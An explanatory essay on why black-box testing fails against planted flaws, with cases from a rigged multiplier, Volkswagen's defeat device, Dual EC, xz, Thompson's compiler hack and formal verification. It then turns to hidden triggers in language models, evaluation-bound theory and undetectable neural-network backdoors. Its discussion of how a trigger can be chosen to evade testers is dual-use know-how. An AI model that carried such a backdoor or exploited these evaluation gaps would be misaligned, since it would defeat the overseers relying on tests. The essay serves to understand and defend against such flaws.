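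Cars that run the same software share its mistakes. If one misreads a certain kind of roadworks, the others probably will too, so their failures can come in clusters. In the extreme case, a program always gives the same answer to the same input, and running one test a million times proves no more than running it once.

Waymo's comparison covers city streets, not freeways, and the five cities get little or no snow. The results therefore provide little evidence about driving in snow, which will matter if the company opens in Toronto in 2028, as El Español says it plans to. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) also reports that nearly half the company's miles in California carry no passenger. Those miles still test whether the cars avoid hitting cyclists, but not whether passengers can get out safely.

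The software changes too. Waymo assesses each new release before using it, so several versions drove the 271 million miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, a single version would need more than 16 months in service to drive 275 million miles. Adding up the miles of different versions makes sense only if the newer ones are at least as safe as the older ones, and the mileage itself cannot show that. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolating from repaired programs also applies here.

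A crash count also misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. 24tv.ua's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в Каліфорнії* (2026) reports that American safety agencies were investigating Waymo cars for illegally passing school buses, including about 20 cases in Austin. Such errors don't change the injury rate if no car touches anyone. Infobae quotes Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that such summary figures can understate unusual cases and minor incidents.

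Tests of narrower products come closer to meeting the four conditions. When a factory inspector pulls bolts at random from a finished batch and loads each one until it breaks, the test meets all four quite well. So does testing the software of an emergency shutdown system, if the software is final, the engineers know the right response to each simulated emergency, and they simulate emergencies in realistic proportions. Getting the proportions right is the hardest part, because real emergencies are rare and engineers have few to copy. The international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

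The bank also meets the conditions if it freezes the classifier and only wants to know how often the classifier makes mistakes on ordinary applications. The result stays useful as long as new applications resemble the old ones, but it does not cover Snoogle's customers.

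## Why is a planted flaw harder to rule out than an accidental one?

The rule of three assumes that testers meet each kind of case about as often as users do. A planted flaw breaks that assumption because its maker puts it where tests are unlikely to find it. Whoever can trigger the flaw also decides how often that happens, as Snoogle's customers do with their loan applications.

Accidental flaws also tend to lie where experienced testers look. Programmers often make mistakes with the last day of February, an empty form or the largest number a box will accept, so a tester who tries those first will usually find more flaws than a tester who picks inputs at random. But someone planting a flaw knows these habits too and can make sure those inputs don't trigger it.

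Suppose a program accepts $N$ inputs, the tester has time to try $m$ of them, and the maker plants a flaw on exactly one. If the maker knows which inputs the tester will try, the maker can put the flaw on another one, and the tests will miss it. If the tester picks inputs at random and keeps the choice secret, the chance of finding the flaw is $m/N$ wherever it is. No black-box tester can do better against a maker who also picks at random, because every untried input is then equally likely to have the flaw.

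With a million inputs and 10,000 tests, the tester finds the planted flaw 1% of the time. The same number of well-chosen tests might find half of all accidental flaws, but that rate doesn't apply to a planted one. If a search with a 1% chance of finding a planted flaw finds nothing, a buyer who started with a 5% suspicion that one exists should lower it only to 4.95%.

### One wrong product in a multiplier

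Dijkstra used a multiplier to show how many cases a tester has to leave out. *Bug Attacks* (Biham, Carmeli and Shamir, 2008) describes what an attacker could do if a multiplier got just one of those cases wrong.

Suppose a processor multiplies 64-bit numbers correctly for every pair except one. A random test hits the bad pair with probability $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. If a billion of these processors each multiplied a billion random pairs a second for ten years, the chance that any of them would multiply the bad pair is about one in a trillion. Biham and colleagues expect that most of the possible pairs will never be multiplied on any processor, so a fault like this could easily stay harmless for as long as anyone uses the chip.

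The flaw stops being harmless once an attacker knows the pair. Biham and colleagues show that if a popular processor multiplies a single pair of numbers incorrectly, even if only the lowest digit of the result is wrong, the attacker could break any key in any program that uses RSA encryption on that processor, unless the program has suitable countermeasures. In some cases, the attacker needs the computer to decrypt only one specially chosen message. The attacker doesn't need physical access and could attack millions of computers over the internet. The $2^{-128}$ probability of hitting the pair by chance gives no protection because the attacker chooses the numbers.

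The attack works equally well whether an intelligence agency planted the fault or discovered it, so an accidental flaw can become as dangerous as a planted one. But whoever planted a flaw already knows where it is, while somebody has to find an accidental one first, and an outsider searching for one bad pair by black-box tests faces the same $2^{128}$ possibilities as the tester.

Rare faults are sometimes found by accident. In the mid-1990s, somebody stumbled on a bug in Intel's Pentium processor that made division slightly inaccurate for extremely rare inputs. Biham and colleagues knew of no one using their attack in practice, but they point out that users have no efficient way to verify that a multiplier has no such bug, since manufacturers usually keep their designs secret. In his 2014 slides *Cryptographic Backdooring*, Aumasson lists a multiplier with one "magic" pair among the possible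 hardware backdoors and calls detection unlikely.

### A trigger of five tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of five, the number of possible triggers is

$$(10^5)^5 = 10^{25}.$$

Trying every five-token sequence at a million a second would take about 300 billion years. If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, a tester can save time by using prompts of 10,000 tokens, each of which contains almost 10,000 such sequences. At a million of these prompts a second, the search would still take about 30 million years, while someone who knows the trigger can type it in a few seconds.

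The maker does face a trade-off in choosing the trigger. A random string of tokens will almost never occur by chance, but it looks odd to anyone who reads the model's logs. An ordinary phrase is easier to slip into an email unnoticed, but honest users will sometimes write it by chance, and one of them may report what happens.

The figure of $10^{25}$ tries also assumes that a partly correct trigger has no visible effect. If each additional correct token changed the model's answers slightly, a tester could find the tokens one at a time, in at most $5 \times 100{,}000 = 500{,}000$ tries.

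### How wrong can an estimate of risk be?

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, preprint, February 2026) quantifies the gap between how often a trigger appears in testing and how often it appears in deployment. The tester draws $m$ inputs at random from the test distribution. At most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs in that distribution set off the hidden behaviour, but at least a fraction $\delta$ of inputs in deployment do.

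Each output has a loss between 0 for harmless and 1 for the worst possible, and $L$ is the difference between the average loss on triggering inputs and the average loss on all others. The tester wants to estimate the deployment risk, which is the average loss in actual use. Srivastava compares a safe product with one that has the hidden behaviour. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two products is no smaller than

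$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is the probability of a clean run, meaning $m$ tests without the trigger. After a clean run the tester has seen the same results from both products, yet their true risks differ by at least $\delta L$. Any single estimate of the risk therefore has an average error of at least $\delta L/2$ over the two products. The formula has a quarter instead of a half because Srivastava's method of proof loses a factor of two.

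Suppose 5% of the applications the bank receives are doctored, and a classifier with the backdoor has an average loss of 0.92 on those and 0.02 on ordinary applications. Then $\delta$ is 0.05 and $L$ is 0.9. The true risk is 0.065 if the classifier has the backdoor and 0.02 if it does not. If $\varepsilon$ is one in ten million and the bank runs 10,000 tests, the bound on the error is about 0.011, which is more than half the risk of a classifier without the backdoor. Running ten million tests would lower the bound to about 0.004.

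The same formula shows why accidental flaws are less of a problem when the tests resemble use. Then $\varepsilon$ equals $\delta$, and the bound becomes $(\delta L/4)(1-\delta)^m$. This is small when $\delta$ is small, because the flaw does little damage, and also when $\delta$ is large, because the tests would almost certainly have triggered the flaw. It is at most about $0.09L/m$, which is less than $L/100{,}000$ after 10,000 tests. With a planted flaw, $\delta$ can stay at 5%, or rise to 100%, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

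### Testers who choose their next question

The bound above covers a passive tester, who takes whatever inputs the test distribution supplies. An adaptive tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs, and can use inputs that the distribution would never produce. Srivastava's bound for adaptive testers is much weaker:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

To prove it, Srivastava has the maker choose the triggering inputs with a random rule that makes each input a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$. The rule is random enough that the tester cannot use earlier answers to predict whether the next input is a trigger. A tester who asks $m$ questions therefore finds a trigger with probability at most $m\varepsilon$, however they choose the questions.

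But the rule scatters triggers just as thinly over the inputs that arise in use, so on average they make up only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of those inputs too, which is why $\varepsilon$ replaces $\delta$ at the front of the formula. With the bank's numbers, the adaptive bound is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, half a million times smaller than the passive one. The tester will probably miss such a flaw, but the flaw does hardly any damage. The abstract posted with Srivastava's preprint gives a larger adaptive bound of $\delta L/16$, which the theorem in the paper does not support.

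Hidden behaviour can be rare in every test and common in use only if someone in deployment knows something the tester does not. In Srivastava's third result, that knowledge is the secret to a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without the secret. Each input has two parts, and the hidden behaviour starts only if applying the function to the second part gives the first. A tester who guesses will practically never produce such a pair. Someone with the secret can work out a matching second part for any first part, so every input in deployment sets off the behaviour and $\delta$ is 1.

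This result holds only if the tester cannot compute the function. Otherwise, the tester could choose any second part, calculate the first from it and set off the behaviour. The result also relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it does not settle whether a maker can hide this kind of lock inside a neural network.

### What the assumptions build in

Srivastava assumes that the unsafe product behaves exactly like the safe one on every input without the trigger. A partly correct trigger therefore has no effect, so a tester cannot find a five-token trigger one token at a time. Srivastava also assumes that the tester sees only outputs and has no access to the inputs that arise in deployment. One assumption favours the tester, which is that any input that sets off the unsafe behaviour immediately reveals that the product is unsafe.

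The gap between $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is an assumption. Srivastava constructs worst cases and states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way, so the theorems do not show how likely a backdoor is in any particular product. There is also some reason for caution about the preprint, because the proof of a later theorem, about inspecting a model's internals, still contains abandoned calculations and a note that the original sample size was too small.

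A gap between testing and use can also arise by accident. Srivastava gives the example of a driverless car that has had little testing in snow. Testers can fix this by testing the car in snow, because snow is an obvious thing to worry about, but a buyer who suspects a planted trigger doesn't know which conditions to test.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, has related results on when tests on some tasks justify a conclusion about all of them. It finds that a tester can certify performance across several environments if the environments overlap enough. It also proves that black-box testing cannot in general certify that a product follows a rule in every case, even when the tester knows that the product is a logic circuit of limited size.

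### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Known cases of planted flaws are a biased sample because they exclude the flaws nobody has found. They can still show what the tests measured and why the tests missed the hidden behaviour.

Regulators in the United States and Europe tested emissions by placing a car on rollers and running it through a fixed pattern of speeds. One American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. As Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It*, the authorities publish these conditions so that an independent party can run the test transparently and fairly. The manufacturer therefore also knows exactly which cases the tester will try.

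Volkswagen's engine software used this information. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the test, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise the software made them less effective, and according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

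In Srivastava's terms, the trigger was normal driving, so $\varepsilon$ was close to 0 and $\delta$ close to 1. The flaw was not a backdoor in the usual sense, because it needed no secret input. The laboratory test switched the bad behaviour off, so repeating the test would have produced the same clean result every time.

Volkswagen had a reason to cheat that buyers could not see. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that the company's soot filter would last only 50,000 miles under normal load, when the standard required 120,000. Reducing the load on the filter outside the test made it last longer.

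The cheating came to light when researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' diesel emissions on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. According to the Congressional Research Service, they found that some vehicles far exceeded the American standards, and this alerted the regulators. Volkswagen at first denied using such software and admitted it in September 2015. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the number of cars sold in the United States at about 590,000.

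Measuring on the road worked because the hidden behaviour was active almost all the time outside the laboratory, so the researchers did not have to guess a trigger. Contag and colleagues later examined 926 versions of the engine software and found possible cheating code in 406 of them. They also found a different, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X.

### Dual EC, where the product never misbehaves

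Programs use random numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed Dual EC, a random-number generator that became an American standard. *Highly-Effective Backdoors for Hash Functions and Beyond* (Bellare, Riepel and Shea, 2024) uses it as the main example of a backdoor.

The standard includes two constants, $g$ and $h$, which are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure often used in encryption. They are related by $h = g^s$ for some whole number $s$. The cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson showed that anyone who knows $s$ can predict the generator's output without knowing its secret seed. Finding $s$ from $g$ and $h$ is impractical, but a designer can choose $s$ first and calculate $h$ from it.

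Ordinary arithmetic gives a small example. The number $5^6$ is 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. One designer might choose the exponent 6, calculate the 8 and publish the pair 5 and 8. Another might pick 5 and 8 without ever working out the exponent. The published numbers are the same, so they cannot show which designer knows the secret. (Here anyone can find the 6 by trying a few exponents, but this doesn't work with numbers as large as those in Dual EC.)

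This case goes beyond the problem of rare inputs. Even a test of every possible seed could not show the buyer whether the designer knows $s$, because the generator produces the same output from a given seed whether or not anyone kept $s$.

Mathematical analysis of the published standard revealed that a backdoor was possible. Bellare and colleagues recount that this happened early but did not prevent widespread use. Later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had kept the key. Reuters reported in 2013 that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. No amount of running the generator could have provided this evidence about the designer's conduct.

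A designer can reduce this kind of suspicion by generating constants with a public procedure that leaves little room for choice. Aumasson describes this idea, called rigidity, for the constants that define elliptic curves. But he notes that there may be an enormous number of such procedures, so a dishonest designer could try many of them and publish the one that gives a convenient result.

### The delay that exposed xz

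According to Bellare and colleagues, the maker of a backdoor wants both utility, meaning that the backdoor works for its maker, and exclusivity, meaning that it works for nobody else. A government that plants a backdoor, for example, doesn't want rival governments to use it. Exclusivity also defeats black-box testers, since they don't have the key either.

The backdoor in xz, a widely used data-compression package, appears to have had both properties. It became public on 29 March 2024, just after Bellare and colleagues had written their paper, and they added a note about it. As they understood it at the time, the attacker would send a certificate, a file that computers use to prove identity, containing a signature and some data the attacker had chosen. When the target computer checked the certificate, it would run different code from usual.

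A test of xz as a compression program would check that compressing and unpacking a file leaves it unchanged, and would not involve certificates. Even a tester who thought of sending millions of random certificates would have had practically no chance of producing a valid signature without the attacker's key.

A programmer discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were taking longer than they should and tracing the extra time to xz. He didn't need the key, because the planted code slowed down logins even when nobody was using the backdoor. Srivastava's assumption that a product behaves exactly like a safe one until the trigger arrives was therefore false for xz, at least if login time counts as part of its behaviour.

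## Does it help to read the source code or prove the program correct?

Dijkstra's argument was about mechanisms that the tester treats as a black box, so a buyer who can look inside might find flaws that testing misses. Suppose a programmer adds a line to a login program that accepts one secret password for every account. A tester who guesses passwords will almost never find the secret one, but someone who reads the source code only has to reach that line.

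But a computer runs a binary, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler translates from the source code. A buyer who reads the source therefore learns about the product only if the binary is a faithful translation.

### A backdoor that appears in no source code

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how a compiler can add a backdoor that nobody could find by reading source code. It begins with a harmless example. In the programming language C, `\v` stands for a vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. The C compiler is itself written in C, and its source can define `\v` by using `\v`. This works only if the compiler that translates the source can already handle `\v`, so somebody has to write the number 11 into the source once and compile it. They can then delete the number, and every later compiler will still produce the right character because it gets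 the 11 from the compiler before it.

Thompson hid a backdoor in the same way. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a second password, which he knew. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the change. So he made a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled this source once, installed the binary and deleted both changes from the source. From then on, the installed compiler added the backdoor to the login program and both changes to any new version of itself, even though the source of both programs was clean.

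Thompson concluded that you can't trust code unless you created all of it yourself. He added that he could have put a backdoor in any other program that handles programs, or even in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

### Compiling the compiler twice

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a defence that uses a second compiler. Suppose a buyer has a suspect compiler $A$, its source code $S$ and an unrelated compiler $T$. The buyer first compiles $S$ with $T$. The result, $A_1$, should behave as $S$ prescribes, although its machine instructions differ from those of $A$ because $T$ translates code differently. The buyer then compiles $S$ with $A_1$. The result, $A_2$, should be exactly what a compiler that follows $S$ produces when it compiles $S$.

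If $A$ has no hidden additions and its maker produced it by compiling $S$ with an earlier copy of $A$, $A$ and $A_2$ are bit-for-bit identical. If $A$ contains Thompson's additions, the two files differ because $A_2$ lacks them.

For a match to be conclusive, $T$ must not contain hidden code that $S$ sets off. It may have other bugs or backdoors, as long as they don't affect this translation. The compilers must also give the same result every time they translate the same source, and the computer that compares the files must report the result correctly. A buyer who doubts $T$ can repeat the check with other compilers, and an attacker would then have to corrupt all of them.

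However, *Reproducible Builds* (2021) points out that people now run far more software than they compile, so hardly anyone meets Thompson's standard. Most people download a binary and trust that it came from the published source. A build is reproducible if the same source, compiled in the same software environment, gives the same binary bit for bit on any machine. According to *Lila* (2026), this lets third parties check that the binary came from that source. If an attacker broke into a company's build server and added code there, a rebuild elsewhere would expose it.

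Ordinary builds often fail this check for harmless reasons. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) lists timestamps and file order as examples. Users also get no protection unless somebody rebuilds the program and warns them of a mismatch. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) finds that very few independent verifiers exist, although important programs such as the Chromium browser are already reproducible.

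Even a perfect match leaves two gaps. If all the verifiers use the same corrupt compiler, they get the same corrupt binary. If the backdoor is in the published source, every rebuild will contain it. To close the first gap, *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) recommends bootstrappable builds, in which people start from a program small enough to check by hand and use it to build larger compilers in stages. For the second, it recommends routine audits of the source.

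### Why no scanner can judge every program

A large product may have millions of lines of source code, so a buyer might prefer to have a scanner check them for a backdoor. No scanner can be right about every program, again because of the halting problem. Given any program $Q$, someone could write a second program that runs $Q$ with its output switched off and then displays its users' passwords. The second program displays the passwords only if $Q$ stops, so a scanner that could always tell whether a program will display passwords could also tell whether $Q$ stops.

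The mathematician Henry Rice proved the general result in the early 1950s. Take any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. (The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but usually far too many to check one by one.)

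The theorem allows a scanner that judges many programs correctly and answers "don't know" about the rest. Makers can also write programs that are easy to judge. Suppose a program accepts a whole number and misbehaves only if the number is even, greater than 2 and not the sum of two primes. To find out whether it has a bad input, a buyer would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742. But the buyer can reject the program and ask for one that comes with a proof that it has no bad inputs.

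### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every input. For example, the following program should return $n^2$ for any whole number $n \ge 0$. It uses only addition and doubling, and starts with $s = 0$ and $k = 0$. While $k$ is less than $n$, it adds $2k+1$ to $s$ and then 1 to $k$. When $k$ reaches $n$, it returns $s$.

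The proof rests on the fact that $s = k^2$ each time the program begins a new round. This is true at the start, when both are 0. If it is true at the start of one round, it is also true at the start of the next, because

$$k^2 + (2k + 1) = (k+1)^2.$$

So $s = k^2$ is still true when $k$ reaches $n$, and the program returns $n^2$. This short argument covers infinitely many inputs without running the program on any of them. A statement like this, which stays true throughout, is called an invariant.

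Now suppose someone adds a line that returns 0 when $n$ is 1,000,003. Three tests missed a line like this in the polynomial example. A proof has to cover every line, so it would now require showing that $1{,}000{,}003^2$ is 0, which is false. The proof fails no matter how rare the input is or who chose it. A planted flaw is therefore no harder to exclude by proof than an accidental one, provided that the specification forbids it.

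The proof assumes that $s$ can be as large as necessary. Many programs store a number in 32 bits, which can hold values only up to $2^{32} - 1$, and start again from 0 when a sum goes past that. Since $65{,}536^2$ is $2^{32}$, such a program returns 0 when $n$ is 65,536. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the program's 32-bit arithmetic.

### A verified operating system kernel

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw there can undermine everything else on the computer. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues presented what they believed was the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel always follows its specification.

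The kernel, seL4, had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to raw machine instructions. The proof was 200,000 lines long, and a program called a theorem prover confirmed every step. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages and covered 7,500 of the lines of C, with about 27 lines of proof for each. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, but nine of those went into tools, libraries and other groundwork, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six.

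The proof starts from an abstract specification, which describes what each operation does but not how. It shows that for every step the C code can take, the specification allows a matching step. So if the code and the specification start in matching states, they stay matched however long the kernel runs. Most of the effort went into proving more than 150 invariants.

The proof covers any behaviour by the programs running on top of the kernel, including malicious behaviour, as Klein and colleagues point out. So if their assumptions hold, no secret sequence of requests can make the C code depart from its specification.

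Student projects and work on a version for another processor found 16 defects before the verification of the C code had properly begun. The verification found another 144. These figures show how much ordinary use can miss, but not how proof compares with the best testing, because the earlier projects were not a thorough test campaign.

### Bugs outside the proof

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. A compiler like Thompson's could therefore have put a backdoor into seL4 without invalidating any step of the proof. Slides from NICTA (2014), an Australian research centre that worked on seL4, describe a later proof that covers the binary, so it no longer depends on the compiler being correct. It still depends on the processor being correct, so it cannot rule out a multiplier that gives the wrong answer for one pair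 of numbers.

Someone also has to update the proof whenever the code changes. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported doing this for seL4 over almost a decade of development. By 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems, the proof files had grown to about 500,000 lines.

Another way to deal with the compiler is to verify it too. CompCert is a C compiler whose central translation steps have been proved correct. In 2011, researchers reported on three years of testing CompCert and ten other C compilers with randomly generated programs. They had no independent source of correct answers, so they compared the compilers and suspected any whose translation gave a different answer from the rest. They found bugs in every compiler, including CompCert, and reported 325 in all.

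CompCert's wrong translations came from the unverified section that first reads the source, which had six bugs. One could make a compiled program treat "−1 is at most 1" as false. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in CompCert's optimizing steps, where every other compiler had bugs, and found none, as we would expect if the proof is sound.

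The same experiment gives some support to Wheeler's method, because the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. But those errors came from accidental bugs, and an attacker who managed to corrupt two compilers could put matching code into both.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three verified systems in which several computers have to cooperate. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned incorrect results. They report that the bugs lay where verified parts met other components: in the specifications, in the code that connects a system to its surroundings, and in auxiliary tools (quoted in Faria, 2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). In more than eight months of searching, they found no bugs in the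 verified protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate.

Both studies suggest that proofs work well for what they cover, and that a buyer should look for flaws where that coverage ends. Sometimes the proof covers only the design and none of the code. Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, gives the example of Raft, a method for getting several computers to agree. A formal check of Raft's design does not catch mistakes that people or language models make when they later write a program from it.

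### Proving the wrong thing

A program can meet its specification and still do something the buyer doesn't want. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is easier to understand than the code and, when both are written in the same notation, a third of its size. The proof also rules out classes of bugs such as crashes and infinite loops.

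Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* warn that a specification may promise too little or too much. For example, it may not guarantee that the system will carry out each request at most once. If a bank's specification leaves this out, a verified program could make the same payment twice.

A specification can even contain the backdoor. A proof that a random-number generator follows the Dual EC standard exactly would not stop whoever kept the secret exponent from predicting its output. Snoogle's bank would struggle to write a full specification of its loan classifier, because it would have to define which applicants deserve a loan. If it could do that precisely, it would have little need to train a classifier.

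A buyer does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. The theorem prover used for seL4 can export its proofs for a small, separate program to check, and the check works equally well on a proof written by a dishonest maker or a language model. Language models could therefore make verification cheaper without buyers having to trust them. But the buyer still has to read what was proved and what the proof assumes, because a dishonest maker could supply a valid proof of something useless, such as "the program always gives an answer."

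### Why secrecy takes two runs

If a specification allows a program to display any four-digit number, a program that always displays the user's four-digit PIN meets it. If the screen shows 4826, that single run doesn't reveal the leak. To find the leak, someone has to run the program again with a different PIN and everything else unchanged, and notice that the number on the screen has changed too.

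Let $x$ be the part of the input that an observer may know, let $s$ be the secret, and let $O(x,s)$ be everything the observer can see when the program runs. A program that involves no chance leaks nothing about the secret if

$$\text{for every } x,\ s \text{ and } s',\quad O(x,s) = O(x,s').$$

This is a claim about every pair of runs, so a counterexample is a pair, as it was for the bank's altered applications. Any single run of the PIN program could also have come from a program that picks numbers at random.

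For this reason, a proof that every run follows the specification does not necessarily show that a program keeps secrets. Klein and colleagues' method guaranteed that the code shared certain security properties with the specification, but they noted that it did not cover all security properties. NICTA's 2014 slides list a separate proof of confidentiality.

The definition also depends on what $O$ includes. Suppose a program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. It displays the same message for every wrong password, but takes slightly longer when the first character is right, so an attacker who can time it can work out the password character by character. A proof that leaves time out of $O$ would not rule out this leak.

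### What Britain learned from Huawei's source code

Britain tried source review on a large scale. In November 2010, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an arrangement with the British government. It examined equipment that Huawei sold to British phone and internet networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior British intelligence official oversaw the centre's work.

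The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* advised that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". But the 2018 report, as DatacenterDynamics quotes it, offered "only limited assurance" because nobody could trace the source code the centre examined to the programs running in the networks.

The centre tried to close this gap by compiling the source itself and comparing the result with Huawei's binary. Huawei supplied four products for a trial. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that the work had exposed deeper problems in how Huawei built its software. The machines that compiled it often contained remnants of earlier builds. Some tools could give different results from the same source, and components with the same version number could differ significantly. The centre managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but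 no British operator could install that version.

The board wrote that until Huawei fixed these problems, nobody could be confident that the source code the centre had examined was "precisely that used to build the binaries" in British networks. It concluded that it could "only provide limited assurance" that the risks could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term.

This finding did not show that Huawei had planted a backdoor. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, did not believe the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state, but an attacker can use an accidental vulnerability too. The board also stressed that matching the source to the binary would not show that a product was well made or secure. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019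 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei said it took the concerns very seriously and quoted the board's description of the British oversight as "arguably the toughest and most rigorous in the world".

Matching improved after that. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had matched eight product builds, but called this "a bespoke project" rather than a regular result of Huawei's build process. Huawei also supplied so many versions that the centre had to analyse five versions of the same 5G base station for four operators. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* recorded eight successful builds for 2020 but found "no overall improvement" in product quality.

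By then the government had changed its policy. In July 2020, it announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027, and the NCSC advised them to stop buying certain products. The 2021 report explains that new American trade restrictions had raised doubts about whether the centre and the NCSC could still provide enough assurance. So the advice did not depend on anyone finding a backdoor.

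### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

China has had similar worries about American hardware. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American company Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip it sold in China. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) noted that some American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips.

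According to Xinhua, the regulator asked Nvidia for explanations and "relevant proof materials". heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* reported this as a demand that Nvidia prove it does not use backdoors. That would be much harder to satisfy, because a company can hand over documents about a chip without showing that the chip has no hidden function.

An Nvidia spokesperson first told the Associated Press that the company's chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). In a longer post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia then argued that backdoors would be "a gift to hackers" and would damage trust in American technology. As a warning, it described the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Security researchers later found fundamental flaws in the chip.

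These may be good reasons for Nvidia not to plant a backdoor, but the post never mentions the H20 and contains no technical evidence that the regulator could check. A foreign buyer also has some reason to worry, because an American agency promoted the Clipper chip, which had a backdoor.

Nvidia could in principle let inspectors read its designs, as Huawei let the centre in Banbury read its source code. The inspectors would then have to confirm that the factory made the chips from those designs. With software, they could compile the source again and compare the result with the original program, but they have no equally simple way to do this with a chip.

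## Can a backdoor in a neural network be impossible to detect?

Someone who reads the source code of a login program can find the line that accepts a secret password. A neural network has no such line, only weights (sometimes billions of them), which a training program sets through many small adjustments that improve the outputs. No programmer chose the weights, so no comments or variable names explain what any of them does.

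A person can work out what a very small neural network computes by reading its weights. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. A neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, weights of 0.73 and 0.91, and a threshold of 1.2 computes "and", because the weights reach 1.2 only when added together. A neuron with weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2 also computes "and". In a network with millions of neurons, however, a rule such as "approve if the loan amount ends in 13.57" may be spread over thousands of weights that also help to judge ordinary applications. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) notes that reverse engineering trained networks is still an active area of research.

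Some backdoors may stay hidden from any tool that runs in a reasonable time, even if better tools make networks easier to read. To prove this, cryptographers first had to define "undetectable".

### Undetectability as a guessing game

Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of an undetectable backdoor can be described as a game. A referee flips a coin. If it lands heads, the referee trains a classifier with an honest method; if tails, with one that plants a backdoor. An inspector receives the classifier and has to say which method produced it. Guessing is right half the time, and the backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector does noticeably better.

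Let $h$ be an honest classifier, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one and $A$ the inspector's procedure. The inspector's advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = \text{"backdoor"}] - \Pr[A(h) = \text{"backdoor"}]\right|.$$

An inspector who flags 20% of backdoored classifiers and 12% of honest ones has an advantage of 8 percentage points and wins 54% of the games. An inspector is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, which measures the strength of the secret key. For an undetectable backdoor, the advantage must shrink faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$, so the maker can make it tiny by choosing a longer key.

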